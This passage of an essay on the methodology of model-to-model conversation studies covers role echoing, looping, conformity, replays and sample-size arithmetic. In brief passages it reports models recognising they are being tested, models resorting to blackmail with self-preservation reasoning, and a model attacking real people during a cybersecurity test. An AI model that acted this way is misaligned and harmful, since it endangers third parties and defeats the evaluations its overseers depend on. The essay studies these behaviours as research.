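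The reader could find these problems only because the logs were open. Another reader used the same files to get a rough measure of looping that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, by running them through a compression program, which shrinks repetitive text the most. The files for Trinity Large, a model from the company Arcee, shrank 57-fold, and those for GPT-5.2 shrank about 11-fold.

### The customer who became the hotel

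Role confusion matters more when models act for someone. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one model try to book a hotel room, buy a car or order industrial supplies on good terms, while another model played the seller. They call it "echoing" when a model abandons its role and adopts its partner's. In one booking, just after the hotel model confirmed the room, the customer model wrote, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!"

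The researchers paired 22 customer models with three sellers, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations. In the sales settings, between 5% and 70% of conversations contained echoing, depending on the model. The average was 32.8% for models that reason before they answer and 37.7% for the others. About 93% of conversations still ended in a completed deal, so a researcher who counted only deals would have missed the problem.

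Echoing doesn't always hurt the model that does it. In one car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The model playing the customer slipped into the role of salesperson and offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000, which was $1,000 less than the dealer's price. The dealer called this a great deal and went to start the paperwork.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing isn't an artefact of a poor set-up, because it persisted when they varied the setting, the amount of reasoning and the description of the customer's role. Even with the most explicit description, which stated that the customer wasn't responsible for the hotel's success, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in roughly two thirds of its conversations.

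This argument covers only the things they varied. They kept the rest of the system prompt the same, so the ablation can't rule out that those lines contributed to the echoing. For the hotel customer, the prompt is rather strange. It mentions a commission and includes the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", although guests don't assign rooms. The simplest role description is "You are a customer agent", which could easily mean someone who works in customer service. In the version meant to prevent echoing, the room is "for yourself", but a few lines later the model is booking on behalf of a human. None of this proves that the prompt caused the echoing, and GPT-5 echoed in only 2–10% of conversations, depending on the setting.

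The customer also received all of the seller's words as user turns. One customer mistook the hotel for its user and decided, in its private reasoning, to keep its goodbye simple because "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway". Customers echoed more than sellers, perhaps because selling is closer to what assistants normally do. Shekkizhar and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they also chose sellers that rarely echoed, which would by itself widen the gap.

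Their most successful remedy was to change the format so that every reply had to include a separate field stating the model's role. This reduced the rate to 9%. They tested it only on GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so the 9% shouldn't be compared with averages that include Gemini Flash. Still, if one extra field makes a large difference, the format was probably part of the problem.

Another remedy backfired. Every few turns, the program added a reminder of the model's role to the end of the model's own last message. The model playing the customer then began writing the reminder itself, and sent it to the hotel along with more language suited to the hotel's role.

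The exact rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. In the same sample of conversations, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0%, Claude Haiku in 40.9% and GPT-4.1 in 46.2%. The study used GPT-4o, so its figures may be too low. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time, but they followed the same instructions, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o applied the definition of echoing well, not that the definition is a good one.

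Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe echoing as unique to conversations between agents. They report no comparison with a human seller, and nothing in the hotel customer's prompt identifies the seller as an AI. If a person had typed the same messages, the customer would have had the same context and the same chance of echoing. A human seller would probably have objected, though, when the customer started welcoming them to the hotel.

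### Models that only continue text

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35 of 50 conversations fell into repetition within 25 turns. The seeds were far more varied than aryaj's: ten sentences each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers and novels, and ten written by GPT-4o. Loops appeared with seeds from every source, so the wording of the invitation can't fully explain them.

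The choice of models is a bigger problem. Both were base models, trained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Each received only the other's last message, which was at most 50 tokens long. In one run, a message listed trips to the local grocery store, pharmacy, post office and library in identical sentences. With only that message as input, a model would naturally continue with another errand. Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies might change the result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that receive the whole conversation.

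It would be more relevant if aryaj is right to suspect that long self-play pushes chat models back towards the habits of base models. aryaj tested several stages of Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from partway through its training. Early in chat training, copies of the model repeated the same safety advice with ever longer chains of postscripts. Later they repeated whole paragraphs. Training on preferred answers brought more variety, including coding tutorials and a fantasy story with a plot that advanced. After further reinforcement learning, four of the five conversations ended in lines like "Just being. Together."

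The early stages fit the theory, but the last one fits less well, because serene endings became more common as training took the model further from a base model. With five conversations per stage, this is only a hint. The comparison's strength is that the harness stayed the same throughout. A distortion common to every run can explain why so many models keep saying goodbye, but not, by itself, why their endings differ.

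### Signs of a test

A model may also behave differently if it realises it is in an experiment. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Zhang reports that two Claudes given only "Hello there" would either argue about which was the real Claude or work out they were in a harness and greet the human operator.

Some clues that a conversation is artificial are easy to remove, such as Davidson and colleagues telling their models that the maze game was timed and had a leader board, which few real users would mention. The partner's writing is harder to disguise. Anthropic had models write imitation user messages, then tested whether the same models could tell the resulting conversations from real ones. *Section 7*, from the same notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card as *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance, while Claude Opus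 4.6 scored 0.19 above chance and Mythos Preview 0.35.

In self-play, a model writes almost every message in the user turn, so newer models have a better chance of noticing that they aren't talking to a human. A relay has the same problem, because pasting a message by hand doesn't make it sound human. However, the models in Anthropic's test were looking for fakes and might not have noticed them otherwise.

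### What an ablation can and can't find

An ablation works well for anything the researcher can change, such as the missing exit or the debating roles that Ko and Geiping replaced with neutral ones. Switching judges takes even less work, because the researcher can rescore the old conversations.

Other features have no neutral setting. The program has to put the partner's words somewhere in the model's context, and each of the three arrangements that Davidson and colleagues describe could affect the replies. Comparing them would show how much the choice matters, but not how the models would behave without any arrangement. A behavior that appeared under all three would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

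An ablation also won't reveal a mistake that it leaves in place, such as a guest who can assign rooms, or show that a report names the wrong system prompt. To find those mistakes, someone has to read the prompts and logs, so the researchers need to publish them.

A result is hardest to interpret when a researcher removes the obvious signs of a test and the model's behavior doesn't change. Those signs may not have affected the model, or it may have had other clues without mentioning them.

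## Which claims each design can support

Open logs let other people find an experimenter's mistakes, but the design may still be wrong for the claim. Relayers are especially prone to this problem because they usually have an interesting conversation first and decide afterwards what it proves. It's safer to start with the claim and pick a design that can support it.

The table compares six designs. In a relay under a written protocol, the relayer sets the procedure and the number of conversations before starting. A field study collects conversations that people had for their own reasons.

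| Design | Existence: it can happen | Frequency: how often | Causal: why | Transfer: elsewhere too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted excerpt | Weak, because cuts may hide the conditions | No, because nobody knows how many attempts there were | No, because there is nothing to compare it with | No, because even the original setting is unclear |
| Full relay log | Yes, under the conditions in the log | Very rough, because there are few conversations | Weak, because nobody ran it without the suspected cause | Weak, because it covers one account at one time |
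| Relay under a written protocol | Yes, and others can repeat it | Yes, if the relayer has the patience for enough runs | Yes, with a comparison group and a blind relayer | Partly, because the app is real but the conversation is staged |
| Harness on the API | Yes, for the API | Yes, because runs are cheap | Yes, because the researcher can change one thing at a time | Weak for app users, who get extra hidden text |
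| Harness driving the real chat apps | Yes, for the app | Yes, but usage limits slow it down | Yes for the messages, no for hidden text that nobody can switch off | Better, but the accounts and messages are still artificial |
| Field study of users | Yes, in everyday use | Only for people like those in the sample | Weak, because users choose what to paste and when | Strong for similar users, because this is everyday use |

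Most of these designs can support a claim that a behavior can occur, but a single design has more trouble showing both what causes the behavior and how models behave in everyday use. An API harness is good for finding causes because the researcher controls most of what the models read, but that control also makes the setting unlike an ordinary chat.

### One claim through six designs

Relayers often report that model A talked model B out of a correct answer. For example, B might correctly identify a bug in a short program, then apologise and change its answer when A insists that the program is fine.

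Shu (2026) found something similar in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*. Seven models judged whether programs were correct, then read each other's verdicts and judged again. One model had caught a real bug but switched to the majority's verdict, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

The relayer claims that B dropped a correct answer and that A's words made it do so. A posted excerpt can support only the first claim, and only weakly. The relayer may have cut a line asking B whether it was sure, or B may have got the answer wrong in three earlier drafts and right only in the one the relayer kept.

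A full log with both windows and every rejected draft rules out those explanations, but not the possibility that B would have changed its answer anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions, picked 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, and asked each copy to reconsider without showing it any other answer. The copies changed 37% of their answers.

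That figure is high partly because the copies already disagreed on these questions, so the model was probably unsure. The rate also depends heavily on the model: on the same benchmark, it was about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. If B changes its answer three times out of four when merely asked to think again, a log in which it changes its answer after hearing from A is hardly any evidence about A.

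A written protocol can deal with this by adding a comparison group. The relayer pastes A's message in half the conversations and only a request to check the answer in the other half. If the relayer fixed the number of conversations beforehand and reports them all, a lucky draft or a well-chosen example can't explain the result either. The relayer's hopes could still influence the result by affecting how the relayer handles a garbled reply or grades an ambiguous one.

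Kirgis and colleagues came close to this design when they had research assistants paste Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT, using new accounts and temporary chats. But the same research assistants also graded ChatGPT's replies as they went, and they could presumably see which ChatGPT model they were using.

An API harness removes the relayer and makes it easy to try dozens of versions of A's message, but it can also introduce biases. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested whether one model could argue another out of a correct answer. It always listed the correct answer as option A and the wrong answer being argued for as option D, so a model with a slight preference for the last option would seem easier to persuade. The experiment also used only questions that the model had initially got right, which includes lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the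 time and has little basis for defending its answer. Shuffling the options would fix the first problem, and asking each question several times beforehand would reduce the second.

Harnesses also lose runs. Shu started with 600 programs but dropped 277 after the first round of discussion because at least one model's reply contained no readable verdict. The dropped programs were more contested. The models had split four to three on 31.1% of them, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. Comparing all 600 programs before the discussion with only the remaining 323 afterwards would have overstated the rise in agreement by about 13 points. Shu avoided this by comparing the same programs throughout. A relayer who discards conversations that "went wrong" creates the same bias and usually doesn't record how many there were.

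Using a program to operate the real apps, as Wang and colleagues did, rules out the objection that B behaves this way only through the API. The difference between app and API matters even for rough comparisons such as "B gives way more easily than C". When Wang and colleagues ranked the systems on each benchmark, the app and API rankings had an average correlation of only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. The accounts had no memory, though, so this design doesn't show how B would behave with a long-time user.

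A field study could look at people who already paste one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion. This would show whether the second chatbot defers to the first in everyday use. It would be hard to tell why, though, since people probably ask for a second opinion when they already doubt the first. The second chatbot might then be responding to the user's doubts, or to a comment such as "I think this one is right".

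The choice of users also limits which claims a study can support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, many of them from a support group. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, but this rate shouldn't be generalized to all users. Such messages were also much more common in longer conversations. The study notes that they could prolong conversations or result from their length, and the logs alone are not enough to tell which.

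### Putting something else in place of A's message

To find out whether A's argument changed B's answer, you have to see how B responds when it is given something else. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this with six small open-weight models. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read a few inserted lines and answered again. The table shows how often a correct answer became a wrong one.

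| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as "Please review the question carefully." | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people who sounded fairly sure | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

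*X is a wrong option.*

A wrong answer with no source given accounted for most of the effect. Attributing it to numbered people made it somewhat less effective, and only citing the expert panel clearly made it more effective. A relayer who thinks that A's reasoning convinced B can therefore test this by pasting only A's conclusion into a copy of the conversation, without the reasoning or A's name. If B accepts the conclusion just as often, the reasoning wasn't needed.

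These percentages won't carry over to the chatbots people usually relay. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the wrong option was the one each model had ranked as the most likely alternative. Even when the inserted lines repeated the correct answer, the models abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers, so the inserted text seems to have confused them as well as persuading them.

Shu ran a similar comparison with seven commercial models, measuring how often all seven agreed. On the 280 programs with usable results in every version, agreement rose from 43.2% to 83.6% when the models reconsidered their verdicts without seeing the others'. That was about four-fifths of the rise that full discussion produced. Showing the models each other's reasoning as well as their verdicts raised agreement by only 4.3 points more than showing the verdicts alone. Each model saw at most 400 characters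 of another's reasoning, so longer arguments might have had a larger effect.

The models changed about the same share of their verdicts in every version, between 10.4% and 11.8%. What they read mostly affected the direction of those changes. When Shu showed them verdicts drawn at random, 89.5% of the changes went towards the majority they saw. This suggests a more modest version of the relayer's claim, in which B was going to waver anyway and A influenced which answer it ended up with.

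The wording of the comparison message also matters. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o its earlier answers to difficult science questions and asked it to answer again, it changed 8.8% of them. When they explicitly asked it to reconsider, it changed 16.7%. If A's message challenges B to think again, the comparison message should too, or the relayer will attribute to A's argument changes that the request to reconsider caused.

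It's also worth having A defend the correct answer in some conversations where B starts out wrong, because a model that never changed its mind would resist every wrong answer but also reject every correction. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) therefore measured how often models accepted correct answers from their peers as well as how often they gave in to wrong ones. When several peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, 23 open-weight models abandoned their own correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions they had to answer from memory.

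Hao and colleagues' results show the difference. In 960 cases, GPT-4o kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but adopted another copy's answer when it saw the copies' choices. It went from right to wrong 295 times, from wrong to right 349 times, and from one wrong answer to another 316 times. A single published case would make GPT-4o look gullible if it went from right to wrong, or open-minded if it went from wrong to right.

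### Replaying the moment when B gives way

A relayer who already has an interesting transcript can return to the point just before B gave way and have B reply 50 times from exactly that context. If B gives way 45 times, the original reply was typical of B in that position, but if B gives way only twice, the original reply was rare. The relayer can then replace A's last message and collect another 50 replies.

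Replays also help with a weakness in Hao and colleagues' method. They treated an answer as stable if it survived a single request to reconsider, and found that the model then adopted a peer's answer in 29.3% of these cases. But some of those answers would probably have changed if they had asked a second time without showing any peers' answers. Several requests per question would give a better idea of which answers were stable.

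*Thought Branches* (2025) applies replays to models' private reasoning. It argues that a single sample isn't enough to show what influenced a decision, so it cuts the reasoning at a chosen sentence and regenerates the rest many times. In scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, the sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did it, although most readers would have taken them for the motive. Similarly, if B writes "you've convinced me", this doesn't prove that A's argument caused B to change its position.

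The same work found that a hint can keep influencing a model's reasoning after someone removes it, because its influence builds up in the text that follows. If the relayer nudged B in turn 5 and B gave way in turn 12, a researcher testing the nudge's effect has to delete it and regenerate everything after turn 5, including A's messages. Replaying only turn 12 isn't enough, because turns 6 to 11 still reflect the nudge.

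Researchers also use replays to investigate incidents. During a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. That incident alone shows only that the model can do this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then re-ran the situation in simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar problems in other companies' models.

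Replaying a conversation, even many times, gives a rate that applies only to that conversation. Fifty replays of the argument about the bug can show that B reliably gives way on that program after that message. To make general claims about B, the relayer needs many programs and many arguments.

### Changing the order, the partner and the relayer

A relayed conversation can show that a model changed its answer only if the model gave one before reading the other model's. If A opens by saying that a program with a bug is fine, and B agrees, B may simply have missed the bug. The relayer could get B's answer first in a separate chat, then run the discussion in both orders. A result that appears in only one order may have more to do with who spoke first than with either model.

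The models can also swap roles, with B arguing for the wrong answer and A defending the correct one. If A gives way just as often, there's no reason to call A persuasive and B weak. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) tested different pairings of eight older models on moral dilemmas. The models differed much more in how easily they gave way than in how well they persuaded others. A's apparent skill in a single relay may therefore just be B's tendency to agree with anyone. Running B with a third model would help tell the two apart.

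B's isolation could also affect whether it keeps a correct answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models in group debates were most likely to drop a correct answer when no other model shared it. When only two models are talking and they disagree, no other model shares B's answer. B might be more likely to keep its answer in a group where at least one other model had also spotted the bug.

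Testing the effect of a label is simpler, because the relayer can paste the same message three times, attributing it to ChatGPT, to a colleague or to no one. Everything else should stay the same, including the punctuation. Choi and colleagues subtract the result without labels from the result with them. By this measure, the labels alone account for about 58 points of Qwen-32B's 61-point gap between switching and keeping its answer.

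The relayer's influence is harder to measure, so it's better to prevent it with a blind test, like the picture test for facilitated communication. A colleague could choose the models, hide their names and label the windows 1 and 2. The colleague would also have A defend the correct answer in a random half of the conversations, and wouldn't tell the relayer what the experiment was about. The relayer would only copy and paste, and a third person would grade the answers.

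Chatbots sometimes mention their own names, and a regular user may recognise their style. So after each conversation, the relayer should guess which model was in which window. Random guessing will get nine or more out of ten right about 1% of the time. A relayer who does that well probably wasn't blind, and the report should mention it.

### How many conversations a comparison takes

If B drops its correct answer in 10% of conversations when someone just asks it to check, and in 30% when it gets A's message, a handful of conversations won't reliably reveal the difference. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately:

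n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. For 10% and 30%, the answer is 62 conversations per group, or 124 in total.

| Rates to tell apart | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 60% | 14 |
| 10% and 50% | 20 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |

Relaying 124 conversations of 20 messages each would take nearly 21 hours, if each message takes half a minute to copy and paste. Replaying a single moment takes only one reply per run, so 124 replays would take about an hour. A person can therefore test a cause by hand in one conversation without much work, but will probably want a program to test it across many.

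It's tempting to get a bigger number by counting turns. Sixty-two conversations of 20 turns contain 1,240 turns, but turns in the same conversation aren't independent, because each one builds on those before it. If ρ is the correlation between turns in the same conversation and m is the number of turns in each, the turns are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = total turns / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

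Kirgis and colleagues had 14 conversations of 20 turns each, or 280 turns, for each combination of model and route. If the correlation between turns in the same conversation were 0.5, those 280 turns would give as much information as about 27 independent turns, and if it were 1, only as much as 14, the number of conversations.

Kirgis and colleagues calculated their margins of error from conversations. GPT-4o's average score for bad behavior was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the app, with standard errors (how far such averages tend to stray by chance) of 1.48 and 1.33. The gap is about 2.7 times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 scored 1.95 through the API and 2.26 in the app, a gap of less than half its standard error. GPT-5's slightly higher average in the app is therefore no good reason to think that it behaves worse there. Both routes used the same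 14 opening messages, so comparing the conversations in matched pairs might give a somewhat more precise answer.

Questions can group results in the same way. Hao and colleagues' 29.3% comes from 3,277 answers, but several answers often concern the same question. Allowing for this gave a 95% interval of 27.5% to 31.2%. Treating every answer as independent would have given about 27.7% to 30.9%, so the adjustment made little difference here. It would matter far more for a relayer whose 62 conversations were all about one bug.

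### A relay to a protocol in 2022

Researchers have relayed messages by hand to a fixed plan before. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) collected conversations between two people, between a person and a machine, and between two machines, then asked judges which speakers were human. When a person took part, an investigator carried the messages. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human, and they were told that the investigator was "just an intermediary".

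According to the methods, each conversation had 24 messages, 12 from each side, on a topic such as films or sport. When the partner was GPT-3, the investigator pasted the person's reply into OpenAI's website after a set name, using fixed temperature and length settings, and sent GPT-3's answer back. This left the investigator far fewer choices than Coyne had. The investigator still knew which partner was the machine, so the relaying wasn't blind.

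A Python program ran the conversations between two copies of GPT-3, so no person relayed the messages. For Blenderbot, Meta's chatbot, the team used the public website. The paper doesn't explain how messages got from one Blenderbot to the other, though someone probably copied them.

The researchers also reran conversations between two copies of GPT-3 when the models repeated themselves or ended the conversation early. They didn't do this when GPT-3 talked to a person, and they kept every conversation between two Blenderbots. Judges took the machines for humans 57% of the time when machines talked to each other and 44% of the time when they talked to people. Part of that gap may come from discarding GPT-3 conversations that would have revealed the machines. That can't explain the gap for Blenderbot, which judges took for human 67% of the time with another machine and 49% with a person.

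GPT-3's prompt told it to "often disagree" and that the conversation never ends, so a long argument between two copies would be weak evidence of GPT-3's character. We know this only because the researchers printed the prompt and described which conversations they had re-run. They reported the basic numbers less carefully. The methods section lists 300 conversations of 24 messages, while the results section lists 82 conversations of 30 messages. The 82 may include only conversations with people, but the two lengths are hard to reconcile.

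### What to publish with a relay

Anyone publishing a relay can save readers much of this detective work by including:

- the claim in one sentence, and whether they settled on it before or after the conversation
- the date, the name of each model, whether they used the app or the API, and the plan and memory settings
- everything they typed to either model, including roles, labels and nudges
- both windows in full, with any rejected drafts
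- the number of attempts, and the rules for stopping a conversation or throwing one out
- who carried the messages, who graded the replies, and what each of them knew
- for a causal claim, what happened when the suspected cause was missing
- the number of separate conversations and questions behind every percentage
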